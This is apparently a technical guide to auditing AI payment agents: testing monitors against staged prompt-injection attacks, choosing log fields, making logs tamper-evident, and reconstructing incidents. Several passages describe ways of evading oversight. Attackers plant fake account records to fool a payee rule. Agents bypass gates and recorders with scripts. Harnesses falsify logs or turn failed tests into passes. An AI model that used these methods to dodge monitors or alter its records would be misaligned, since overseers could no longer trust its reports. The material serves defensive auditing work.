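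2. Collect harmless runs from real work, including awkward ones such as a supplier that really has changed banks, and report how many there are of each kind. For one detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested, the share of alarms that were right at a 2% attack rate was 11.7% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they all looked suspicious.
3. Stage attacks on a copy of the agent connected to a simulated bank, and vary their wording. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the successful AgentDojo attacks they used and in none of the harmless runs, so a monitor can score almost perfectly there by recognising the phrases. Someone who has read the rules should also try to get round them.
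4. Count failed attacks separately. The generic rules flagged 938 of the 4,749 failed attacks on GPT-4o. Counting these runs as harmless would lower the false alarm rate from 29.3% to 20.0% without any change to the monitor.
5. Replay the logs and report both rates with the numbers of runs behind them. For each attack the monitor detects, check which call raised the alarm and whether the money had already gone.
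6. Compare the monitor with a trivial one that flags every payment. If the two give the same verdicts, the log probably lacks the events that the rules depend on, as happened with approvals in AgentDojo.
7. Calculate the share of alarms that would be right at several plausible base rates, since the firm is unlikely to know the true one.
8. Put the monitor in front of the agent while it works with the simulated bank, and count both the attacks that succeed and the invoices it still pays correctly. Repeat this whenever the model or its tools change.

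## Deciding what the log must record

A firm has to choose what its harness will store before it knows which payment someone will dispute. It can start from the verdict an auditor will have to reach and work back to the records that verdict requires. Nian and colleagues divide the verdict into five parts, each covering a different question and setting a different requirement for the log.

| Question | Condition | Main measures |
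|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the share of the necessary fields recorded for each |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | The share of a run's phases, such as an approval or a retry, that appear in the log, and the total length of the missing ones |
| Did it keep the rules? | Policy checkability | The share of rules that a checker can decide from the log |
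| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who gave the instruction |
| Can the evidence be trusted? | Evidence integrity | A four-level scale, from entries that anyone can change unnoticed to digitally signed ones |

A log can be complete by one measure and incomplete by another. If the harness records the name of every `send_payment` call but not the arguments, the log includes every payment but not the amounts or recipients. A log that covers nine of a run's ten phases could be missing one step or a thousand, depending on how long the missing phase was.

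Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on all of these measures, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. They don't say how to choose the thresholds. Whatever the thresholds, averages are a poor guide for payments, because a log that records 99% of payments in full doesn't help if the supplier complains about one of the others.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

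Nian and colleagues also prove that a rule is undecidable from the log if it needs a field that none of the entries relevant to the rule contains, however many events the log holds. This follows directly from their definitions, under which a rule is decidable only if the relevant entries together supply every field it needs.

Two runs of the invented invoice agent show why the definition makes sense. In the first run, the bookkeeper approves the paper supplier's invoice and then refuses the window cleaner's. In the second, she approves the window cleaner's and then refuses the paper supplier's. The agent pays the paper supplier both times. If the harness records her answers but not which invoice each one concerned, both runs produce the same log:

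```
09:02  read_inbox        result=2 invoices
09:04  request_approval  answer=yes
09:05  request_approval  answer=no
09:07  send_payment      invoice=207 amount=1840.00 result=confirmed
```

A checker that reads only this log must give both runs the same verdict. A verdict of "kept" or "broken" would be wrong for one of them, because the agent kept the approval rule in the first run and broke it in the second. Recording more events would not help unless at least one of them showed which invoice she was answering about.

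Now suppose the harness creates an identifier whenever it shows the bookkeeper an invoice, and copies that identifier onto any payment of the same invoice. The log of the second run becomes:

```
09:02  read_inbox        result=2 invoices
09:04  request_approval  approval_id=A31 answer=yes
09:05  request_approval  approval_id=A32 answer=no
09:07  send_payment      approval_id=A32 invoice=207 amount=1840.00 result=confirmed
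```

| Rule | Without the identifier | With the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds €5,000 | Kept | Kept |
| The agent looks up the supplier before each payment | Broken | Broken |
| Every payment above €1,000 has an earlier "yes" for the same invoice | Undecidable | Broken |
| The agent never pays an invoice after a "no" | Undecidable | Broken |
| Only the bookkeeper answers approval requests | Undecidable | Undecidable |

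The share of decidable rules rises from 40% to 80%. To decide the last rule, the harness would also have to record who answered.

The converse of the proposition is false. If one payment in ten carries an approval identifier, the field is no longer missing from every entry, but the approval rule is still undecidable for the other nine. A rule may also need fewer fields in some runs than in others. A payment of €600 complies with the approval rule whether or not anyone approved it, but the rule would still be undecidable under Nian and colleagues' definition, which gives each rule a fixed list of fields.

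If the log contains every tool call, a missing supplier lookup shows that the agent broke the second rule in the table. Otherwise, the agent may have looked up the supplier without the harness recording it. Nian and colleagues regard telling "did not happen" from "happened but nobody recorded it" as an open problem, and suggest that the harness mark the start and end of each phase. An auditor who finds a start without an end then knows that something is missing.

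### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that a harness should record for every event. The right-hand column gives an example for the invented agent.

| Field | What it holds | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Clock time | An approval is less than 24 hours old |
| `actor` | The person or program that acted | Only the bookkeeper gives approvals |
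| `tool` | The function called | The agent uses only its four tools |
| `action` | The kind of action | Every payment needs an approval, whichever tool makes it |
| `object` | The thing acted on, such as an invoice | The approval and the payment concern the same invoice |
| `recipient` | The payee or addressee | Payments go only to accounts in the supplier file |
| `source` | Where a value came from | The account number came from a supplier lookup |
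| `approval_id` | The approval that the action relies on | Each approval covers only one payment |
| `session_id` | The run the event belongs to | The agent never pays a supplier added during the same run |
| `state_before` | The relevant state before the action | The agent pays only invoices marked "unpaid" |
| `state_after` | The relevant state after the action | Every paid invoice is marked "paid" |
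| `trust_domain` | Whether the source is one the firm trusts | No account number comes from an outside email |

Kekatos and colleagues say that the harness has all of this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. That seems optimistic for the two state fields, since the harness in the invented example would have to query the accounts system before and after each payment. The list also has no field for the amount, so checking the €5,000 limit would require logging the call's arguments as well.

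The harness should fill in `source` and `trust_domain` itself, since it can match each reply to its call, and should never copy them from the text of an email. As described earlier, an attacker could defeat the original payee rule by faking where an account number came from. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line formatted like an account record in each of 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged, after which the rule missed 94% of them. The safer version, which accepts only replies to the agent's own lookups, still flagged all 403. Without planted lines, the two versions gave identical results, so a test with no attacker would not have shown that the original was unsafe.

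### Why an approval field can stay empty

Adding `approval_id` to the log doesn't help if the agent never asks for approval. The approval counts given earlier amount to 0% of runs in AgentDojo, 0.6% in STAC (before the harmful step) and 52.5% in τ-bench (before the change). These shares rise with the number of user messages per run, which is exactly one in AgentDojo and averages 2.6 in STAC and 7.1 in τ-bench. STAC's users could approve a harmful step, but its attacks are designed so that the agent reaches that step without asking them.

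None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool. Customers gave permission in ordinary chat messages, so a log of tool calls alone would have contained none of the 1,039 approvals the researchers found. To record a message like "yes, go ahead" as an approval event, someone has to judge what the customer meant. The invented firm avoids this problem by giving each invoice its own approval button for the bookkeeper to press.

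Even in τ-bench, where agents must get confirmation before making a change, many approvals seem to be missing. About 89% of its runs contain a change, and only about 59% of those have a recognisable approval before it. In the rest, the agent may not have asked for approval, or the researchers' search may have missed it.

### Formats in use and formats proposed

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to record what their software does. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation and has a start time, an end time and usually a link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. For the invented agent, one span could cover the whole run, with a smaller span inside it for each payment.

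The OpenTelemetry (OTel) conventions for generative AI suit a developer who wants to find out why a run was slow or failed. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that they identify the agent and its version, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints, which an auditor needs to know. A firm could add its own fields, but other companies' audit software would not recognise them. Recording the content of messages is also optional, according to TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for managing AI models. A firm that leaves this option off may find out after an incident that it has the length of every model call but none of the text.

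The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that they were in "Development" status in May 2026 and that every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the parts about generative AI. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider. Anyone who compares logs from different months has to know which version each log follows.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format intended for auditors. It is a draft, not yet a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF listed the first version, dated 29 March 2026, as an individual document that no part of the organisation had taken up. A second version appeared on 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews it.

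The second version also has twelve mandatory fields, though they differ from those of Kekatos and colleagues. Its mandatory fields include the agent's identity and version, the session, the action's type and outcome, and a link to the previous entry. No field it defines for every entry, mandatory or optional, links a payment to its approval. An entry can record that a person overrode the agent, but to check the bookkeeper's rule, a firm would have to add an approval identifier to the details of each payment.

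One mandatory field indicates whether the recording program wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because an entry written afterwards can show that a payment happened but not that a gate checked it first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. If the harness crashes just after sending a payment order, an auditor who finds the earlier entry knows to ask the bank what happened. The field doesn't prove when the entry was written, however, because a badly written or dishonest program could write it late and label it "before".

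Other people at the IETF are working on the same problem, but there is no agreed format yet for the firm to adopt. The proposal for a meeting on *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* lists a data model for audit records among the things still required.

### Retries, refusals and handovers

Many logs record only the calls that succeeded. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the text, and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log records only the sent email, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or found a way around the rule.

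Each attempt therefore needs its own entry, with the arguments, the gate's verdict, the reason and the identifier of the attempt it follows. Aegis, the gate described earlier, comes close to this by recording allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as distinct states, along with their full arguments. Sharif's format lists standard reasons for a refusal, such as a missing permission.

A timeout needs particular care because it leaves it unclear whether the bank carried out the order. If the harness retries the order with a new identifier, the log shows two payments, and an auditor cannot tell from it whether the second was a retry. If both orders carry the same identifier, the auditor can see that the second was a retry and can check the bank statement for a duplicate payment.

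When one agent hands work to another, it can become hard to trace who is responsible. Suppose the invented firm adds a second agent that reads the invoices and tells the first one what to pay. The payment agent's log now shows an instruction from another agent, but not the email that led to it or the bookkeeper's original request. In the first version of Sharif's draft, the agent that hands over work records the recipient and a hash of the task, which is a short code computed from the task's text that changes if the text changes. If agents work in parallel, each has its own session, and the handover entry names the new session so that an auditor can follow it.

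Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose recording more of the chain in every log entry: the program that acted, the person responsible, the approval in force, and the number of times the agent has already used that approval. The count lets a checker see from a single entry that an agent is paying twice on one approval.

### The model, its instructions and its context

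After a wrong payment, the firm will want to know whether anything has changed since the agent last paid correctly. Sharif's format requires the version of the agent software but makes the name of the model optional. For many incidents, the model seems more important to record, because a firm can switch models without changing its own software. The log should record the exact version of the model, since a general name like "latest" can refer to different models in different months.

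The agent's instructions and tool descriptions affect its behaviour too. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording a hash of each rule file, tool description and recalled memory whenever the harness assembles a prompt. A hash shows that a text changed but not how, so the firm also has to keep the texts themselves. They take up little space because the firm needs to store each version only once.

In long runs, the harness may replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, which can omit the user's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test called ConPACT, in which summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If the bookkeeper writes "don't pay the printer this week" and the summary omits it, the agent may pay the printer because it no longer has her instruction. An auditor needs both the summary and the full text it replaced to discover this. Shah and Kathrotia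 report that, in 240 runs, records of such steps caught violations that logs of tool calls missed. They built both the recording software and the test of it, and inserted the faults themselves, so the result shows that the records can help, but not how often such faults occur in practice.

### What a detailed log costs

Storage is the smallest of the costs for a firm like this one. The model receives the whole conversation again at every step, so a careless harness can store the same text many times. Suppose a run has 50 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens. Storing the full prompt every time takes

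2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

or about 10 megabytes of text. Storing only what each call added takes 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 megabytes. With 200 runs a month, that is 2 gigabytes compared with 80 megabytes. Searching the records can be harder than storing them. Greptime says that when OpenTelemetry used a separate event for each message, long conversations became difficult to query.

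Privacy is a more serious problem. The invented agent's log would contain suppliers' names, bank details and anything else people put in their emails. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with data protection law, which requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. They suggest several remedies but do not show which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

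Passwords and access keys are easier to handle. Anyone who can read a log containing the bank login may be able to make payments. The harness can replace the login with a label, such as "bank login 2", before it writes the entry. The auditor still learns which login the agent used and almost never needs the password itself.

### Redaction

The first version of Sharif's draft keeps personal data out of the log by forbidding raw inputs and outputs. The entry for a payment contains a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves. If the firm still has the payment order, an auditor can compute its hash and confirm that it matches the entry. But an auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the payment exceeded the €5,000 limit, because the log doesn't include the amount. The draft allows firms to keep the raw data in a separate system with restricted access, and a firm that wants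 to check payments against its rules would need to do so.

Hashed values can also sometimes be recovered by guessing. Someone who knows every argument except the amount could hash all 500,000 possible amounts up to €5,000 in about a second and see which one matches. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. They would keep any full text that an auditor may need in an encrypted or access-controlled store. If the agent has a long-term memory, they would keep the text behind each memory for as long as the memory exists, so that an auditor can trace its source.

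The invented firm would probably do best to keep amounts, times, invoice numbers and approval identifiers in the main log, and emails and account numbers in a restricted store. A checker could then test compliance with most of the payment rules without reading anyone's emails.

People can also ask a firm to erase their data. Sharif's solution is to replace the erased entry with a "tombstone" that records the entry's identifier, its time and the reason for the deletion. Later auditors can see that the agent made a tool call at that point, but they can't tell whether it followed any rule that depends on the erased details. The firm should therefore erase individual fields where it can, such as a name in an email, instead of the whole entry. It should also control who may create tombstones, since an employee could use one to remove evidence of a mistake.

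### Sampling

Some firms reduce log volume by keeping only a sample of runs. A firm that keeps one run in ten can still estimate how often its agent breaks a rule, though less precisely. But if a supplier complains about a particular payment, there is a 90% chance the firm has no record of the run that made it.

Sampling individual events is worse. Suppose the bookkeeper approved every payment and the harness independently keeps each event with a probability of 10%. Nine out of ten payments in the log will be missing their approval, and a checker that assumes the log is complete will report a breach. The harness should at least record that it sampled the events, so the checker can return "undecidable" instead of "broken".

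If the firm has to save space, it can keep only a sample of the model's text while still recording every payment, approval, refusal and handover. An auditor could still check whether any run followed the payment rules, but would often be unable to read what the model wrote before it paid.

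## Making changes to the log detectable

Suppose the bookkeeper refused the €1,840 invoice and the agent paid it anyway. The firm's insurer covers wrong payments only if a person approved them, and the log the firm sends to the insurer contains a "yes" from the bookkeeper. The insurer needs to know whether somebody changed that entry after the payment.

At least three parties could have changed the log. The agent could have if it has a command-line tool and the log is an ordinary file on the same machine. It might delete the file just to free disk space when asked, without trying to hide anything. An intruder who takes over the machine could remove the entries that show how a forged invoice got through. The firm, which operates the agent, has full access to the log and has money at stake.

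A record is weak evidence if the process it describes can write to it, because whatever went wrong with the process may also have affected the record. In their IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) accept that an agent's own records are useful to the people who run it, but argue that these records alone cannot give a third party evidence that the agent's side cannot later deny.

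The methods below make a log tamper-evident. They let a checker detect later changes but do not prevent them. Most are much older than AI agents.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest protection is storage that accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions. An agent whose login can only add entries cannot rewrite earlier ones, though it can still add false ones. An administrator who can turn off the restriction can change or delete any entry without leaving a trace in the log. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log that the operator runs still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

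A hash chain makes some of these changes visible. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. H is usually SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output.

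In the table, someone has changed the bookkeeper's answer in entry 3 from "no" to "yes". The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content after the change | Stored hash | Hash recomputed from the changed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox result=1 invoice` | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | `look_up_supplier result=found` | b290 | b290 |
| 3 | `request_approval invoice=207 answer=yes` | 4fd8 | **91b5** |
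| 4 | `send_payment invoice=207 amount=1840.00` | e613 | **2d70** |
| 5 | `run_end` | 0a97 | **c3f2** |

A checker that recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 3. If the culprit replaces only that entry's hash, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose stored hash depends on the old one. To hide the change, the culprit has to replace the last three hashes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain is then consistent again. Its last hash has changed from 0a97 to c3f2, but only someone who kept the old value can detect the change.

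A hash chain alone therefore detects accidental damage and changes by someone who cannot rewrite the later entries, but not changes by someone who holds the whole chain and recomputes the hashes. It also doesn't detect entries deleted from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens agents' genetic designs for biosecurity risks, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the firm deletes entries 4 and 5, the record of the payment disappears and the remaining three entries still pass the check. To detect this, a checker needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a separate source.

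Chains also make personal data harder to erase, because removing a name from an old entry changes the entry's hash. Sharif's format leaves a tombstone containing the original hash, so a checker can confirm that the next entry still matches it. However, neither the chain nor the original signature covers the tombstone's own text, such as the reason for the deletion. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, avoids this problem by keeping sensitive text outside the chain and chaining only the text's hash. An operator can then erase the text without breaking a link, and the system adds an entry recording the erasure.

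### Keys and signatures

If the recorder uses a keyed hash, an intruder who can edit the log but lacks the secret key cannot recompute the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trials on ten-entry logs, in which the testers changed fields, removed a middle entry, swapped entries and forged hashes. The checker detected every change. This result follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly test whether the code is correct. They did not include cutting off the end of the log or rewriting it with the key.

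A keyed hash is less useful for convincing an insurer. To check it, the insurer needs the same key the firm used to create it, so either of them could have forged the log.

Digital signatures solve that problem by using two keys. The recorder signs each entry with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to create one, so the insurer can detect changes made by anyone without the private key. But if the firm holds that key, it can change the "no" to "yes", recompute the chain and sign everything again. The optional signatures in Sharif's format normally use the agent's own key, which the agent's operator is likely to control. Nian and colleagues' four-level scale for the integrity of evidence has the same gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists its levels as none, append-only, hash-chained and signed, so a log could reach the top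 level even if the firm under audit holds the only private key.

An intruder may also steal the key. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies older logging methods to agents, credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with a way to protect entries written before a break-in. After each entry, the recorder derives a new key from the current one and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in at three o'clock finds only the three o'clock key and cannot use it to forge entries from two o'clock. The method does not stop an operator who kept the first key from forging entries, and it does not protect entries written after the break-in.

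### Merkle trees

To check a chain, an auditor has to process every entry up to the latest hash. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check a single entry without seeing the others. The recorder hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, called the root.

Suppose the log has eight entries and the insurer wants to check entry 3. The firm hands over that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The insurer hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final value with the root. These three hashes are an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so for a million entries the proof needs

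log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes

A second kind of proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier version unchanged. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Merkle trees already protect the public logs of certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so the method works at very large scale.

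The tree reduces the work of checking but does not by itself expose a dishonest operator. If the firm changes entry 3 and builds a new tree, the inclusion proof for the false entry will be valid against the new root. To detect the change, the insurer must know the root from before it was made. An inclusion proof also shows only that an entry is in the log, not that the agent made no other payment.

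### Depositing the latest hash with someone else

Both the chain and the tree therefore depend on someone outside the firm keeping a hash. The invented firm could email its accountant every evening with the latest hash and the number of entries. If the accountant has "0a97, five entries" and the firm later presents the version that ends in c3f2, or one with only three entries, the accountant's copy will reveal the change. The accountant does not need to see any payments.

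The deposit covers only what the log contained at that moment. If the bookkeeper refuses an invoice at noon and the firm changes her answer at three, the evening's hash will match the false version. More frequent deposits shorten the time available for such changes but do not eliminate it. The accountant must also keep the hash safe and refuse to cooperate in a fraud.

The firm could instead use a timestamping authority, which signs a hash with the time it arrived. The signature proves that a version of the log existed by then, but not that it was the only one. The firm could get two versions timestamped and later show whichever suits it. A public transparency log, which publishes the hashes it receives, makes conflicting versions easier to find. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several such logs and comparing them if one might be compromised.

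BioFirewall and aiAuthZ can both supply the latest hash for an outside deposit, but neither makes the deposit, so the operator must arrange it. Until that happens, outsiders have no protection against the operator rewriting the log.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these methods in one system for agents. For each action, the recorder stores the requested call, the policy verdict, any human approval, what ran and what changed as a result. It also stores where the data, the code and any delegated authority came from. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

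The recorder chains the entries and puts each batch of, for example, 100 into a Merkle tree. If Mₜ is the root for batch t, it calculates

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and deposits Rₜ on a public blockchain. Each deposit depends on the one before, so removing a whole batch leaves a mismatch. The contents of the entries stay with the operator, which can encrypt each one under a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand then needs only three keys.

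The paper reports that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but these totals include ordinary logging. An ordinary log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event in the same test, so the more detailed format and the protections together add about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Preparing a deposit takes roughly 30 milliseconds at the end of each batch. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

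Deposits for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. They also assumed one event per second, so a batch of 100 events would fill, and be deposited, every 100 seconds. The invented agent handles 200 invoices a month with five events each, so its batches would take about three days to fill. The firm should make its deposits at fixed times instead of waiting for a full batch.

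To test detection, the researchers made each kind of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| Change | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With deposits as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because each entry's hash was stored in the next entry, and the final entry had none after it. The perfect scores for Merkle trees apply to a culprit who changes an entry but leaves the stored tree alone. Someone with full control of the machine could rebuild the tree, and only a root deposited earlier would reveal the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, after a break-in, detecting that the end of the log is missing requires a copy on another machine.

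Detecting changes to the log assumes that at least one of the following holds: the deposited hashes remain available and unchanged, the checkers' keys and any outside monitoring are secure, or a copy of the log exists elsewhere. One is not always enough. If the hashes survive but the log entries are lost, the hashes can prove that a log existed but not what it contained. An operator can also postpone deposits, so someone has to watch for late ones.

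The researchers also describe blockchain deposits as the only option they tested that lets a neutral third party check the log without first agreeing on an intermediary. This is accurate, but they tested no other kind of deposit. The fictional firm and its insurer could agree on a timestamping authority or a transparency log when they sign the policy, and the researchers accept that this may be cheaper and simpler.

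According to the paper's abstract, the recorder captures each agent action, but the design goals explicitly exclude any guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. If the agent pays through a script that bypasses the recorder, the payment will be missing from the log and every hash will still match. As future work, the researchers suggest running the program that executes tool calls inside protected hardware. The hardware could then sign a statement identifying the program that was running, and an auditor could check that it was the published version. This would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

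### Signed receipts for tool calls

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, makes a stronger claim. His system wraps each tool, and a separate local service signs a receipt for every call:

Rᵢ = ⟨id, tool, hash of arguments, hash of result, tᵢ, σ⟩

where tᵢ is the time and σ is the signature. The service rejects any call that arrives without going through the wrapper or that uses an undeclared tool. Gupta concludes that an agent "cannot perform an undetected operation", because every valid tool call must pass through this step.

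The argument applies only to routes that the service controls. An agent with a command-line tool and the bank login can use a script to bypass the service, just as it can bypass a gate. At best, the service would then sign a receipt for the script, but the receipt would not identify the payment the script made.

Somebody could also delete the receipt for a payment later, and the remaining receipts would not reveal the gap. Their signatures would still be valid, and the formula contains no sequence number or link to the previous receipt. Gupta compares the log to an uneditable diary but does not explain what makes it uneditable.

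His own results do not support complete coverage either, since the receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the sequence of actions in only 85% of test episodes. The comparison with other systems is hard to interpret, because the table gives a system without receipts a score of 62% on a measure defined by signed receipts. The text also puts false alarms below 7% and the time to stop a breach at about six seconds, but the table gives 9% and 9.2 seconds.

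### An unaltered log can still be false

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harness records something false. They added a hash chain to aider, a programming agent, and modified its harness to falsify the log during the run. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

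Harnesses can also leave events out of the log without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The logs looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had recorded the traffic separately.

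Careful reading is a poor way to detect changes to a log. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had changed the logs they saw. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Zhao proves a more general limit. Suppose an auditor has only the firm's own records and concludes from them that the agent never paid an unlisted account. If the agent had made one such payment and the harness had not recorded it, the firm's records would be identical, so the auditor would reach the same conclusion, and it would be false. Signatures, hash chains and outside deposits do not help, because they protect only the entries that the firm submitted. Showing that the agent kept the rule therefore requires evidence from outside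 those records. A breach can be easier to establish, since one authentic entry for a payment to an unlisted account may be enough.

Cryptography also cannot show that an action was permitted. A valid signature on the log entry for a €1,840 payment shows that the holder of a particular key signed the entry. Whether the payment complied with the approval rule depends on the rule and on the bookkeeper's answer.

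### Records that the harness does not write

Sequence numbers help detect missing entries. aiAuthZ numbers every entry in its chain, so its checker can distinguish a gap in the numbering from an altered entry. But an action that never reaches the recorder gets no number and leaves no gap. The invented firm could have its gate assign each payment a number before the harness logs it, and send that number to the bank as the payment reference. A reference that appears on the bank statement but not in the log would reveal a lost entry, and a payment with no reference would probably have bypassed the gate.

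Moving the recorder out of the agent's reach also helps. Sharif's format lets an agent write its own log at the lowest levels of trust, but he recommends a separate recorder with its own key at the higher ones. In his draft, he reasons that a separate recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. This is true if an outsider runs the recorder, but if the firm runs both programs, it can still change the log even though the agent may no longer be able to.

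Dai and colleagues built such a recorder for their tests. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. They then compared the two records in both directions. Anything only in the outside record had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything only in the harness's log had been invented or altered. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified aider runs. In a later test, with rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs.

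The recorder has to observe what happens on the computer as well as what the model receives. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the outside copy of the messages contained the same false line. The recorder had separately logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to report success or failure, and the exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure. It would not have exposed a change to the rest of the program's output.

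An operator who controls the outside recorder could falsify its records too. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their recorder's byte for byte. The operator in this test was honest, so the result shows that a provider's copies can provide a useful comparison, but it doesn't show how often that comparison would expose a dishonest operator. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

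For payments, the firm should compare the log with the bank statement, which is an outside record, and look for payments that appear in only one of the two. A mismatch still needs an explanation. In an example Zhao constructed, a company's mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the firm's agent has its own bank login, which the bookkeeper never uses, the firm can largely rule out that a person made an unlogged payment through the agent's account.

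This comparison depends on the other party. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of an operator who colludes with everyone else involved. Some actions involve no outside party. The bank can confirm that €1,840 left the account, but it has no record of whether the agent looked up the supplier first, because the supplier file is on the firm's own computer.

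## Reconstructing what happened and who was responsible

In the invented example, the paper supplier writes three weeks after the payment to say that its €1,840 never arrived. The firm wants to know how the money went astray and who should bear the loss. Its log of the run contains these entries:

```
09:02  read_inbox        result=invoice 207, 1840.00, "new account" ending 4471
09:03  look_up_supplier  name="Muller Papier" result=none
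09:04  request_approval  invoice=207 amount=1840.00 answer=yes
09:06  send_payment      invoice=207 amount=1840.00 account=4471 result=confirmed
```

The supplier file lists the company as "Müller Papier", with an account ending in 9920. In this version of the example, the harness has no gate that checks account numbers.

### From the complaint to the findings

An investigator could proceed as follows.

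1. Preserve the records before anyone restarts or updates the agent. The firm copies the log, the emails, the agent's instructions and the supplier file, and checks the log against the hash it deposited with its accountant. It also asks the model's provider to keep its own copies, which is urgent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under such a policy, the firm would have about nine days left.
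2. Put the events in order. The clocks of the firm, the bank and the mail server may differ by minutes, so links between entries are safer than times. A result must follow the call that has the same identifier, for example.
3. Test the coverage of the log. The investigator looks for calls without results and gaps in the numbering, and lists what the log cannot answer. Here it records that the bookkeeper approved the invoice and the amount, but not whether her screen showed the account number. The code of the approval screen can settle that.
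4. Compare the log with outside records. The bank statement confirms one payment of €1,840 to the account ending in 4471. The supplier says that it never sent the email and has not changed banks.
5. Locate the decisive step. The rule was broken at 09:06, but the agent had already failed to find the supplier at 09:03, because it left out the umlaut.
6. Test rival causes by replay. The investigator connects a copy of the agent to a simulated bank and runs it 20 times from just before the lookup. It pays the wrong account 14 times. If the lookup finds the supplier, it does so once in 20 runs. If the email contains no account number, it never does, and asks the bookkeeper instead. The forged email and the failed lookup therefore both contributed.
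7. Write down each finding with the evidence for it and a level of confidence.

The findings might look like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid €1,840 to the account ending in 4471 | Log and bank statement | Very high |
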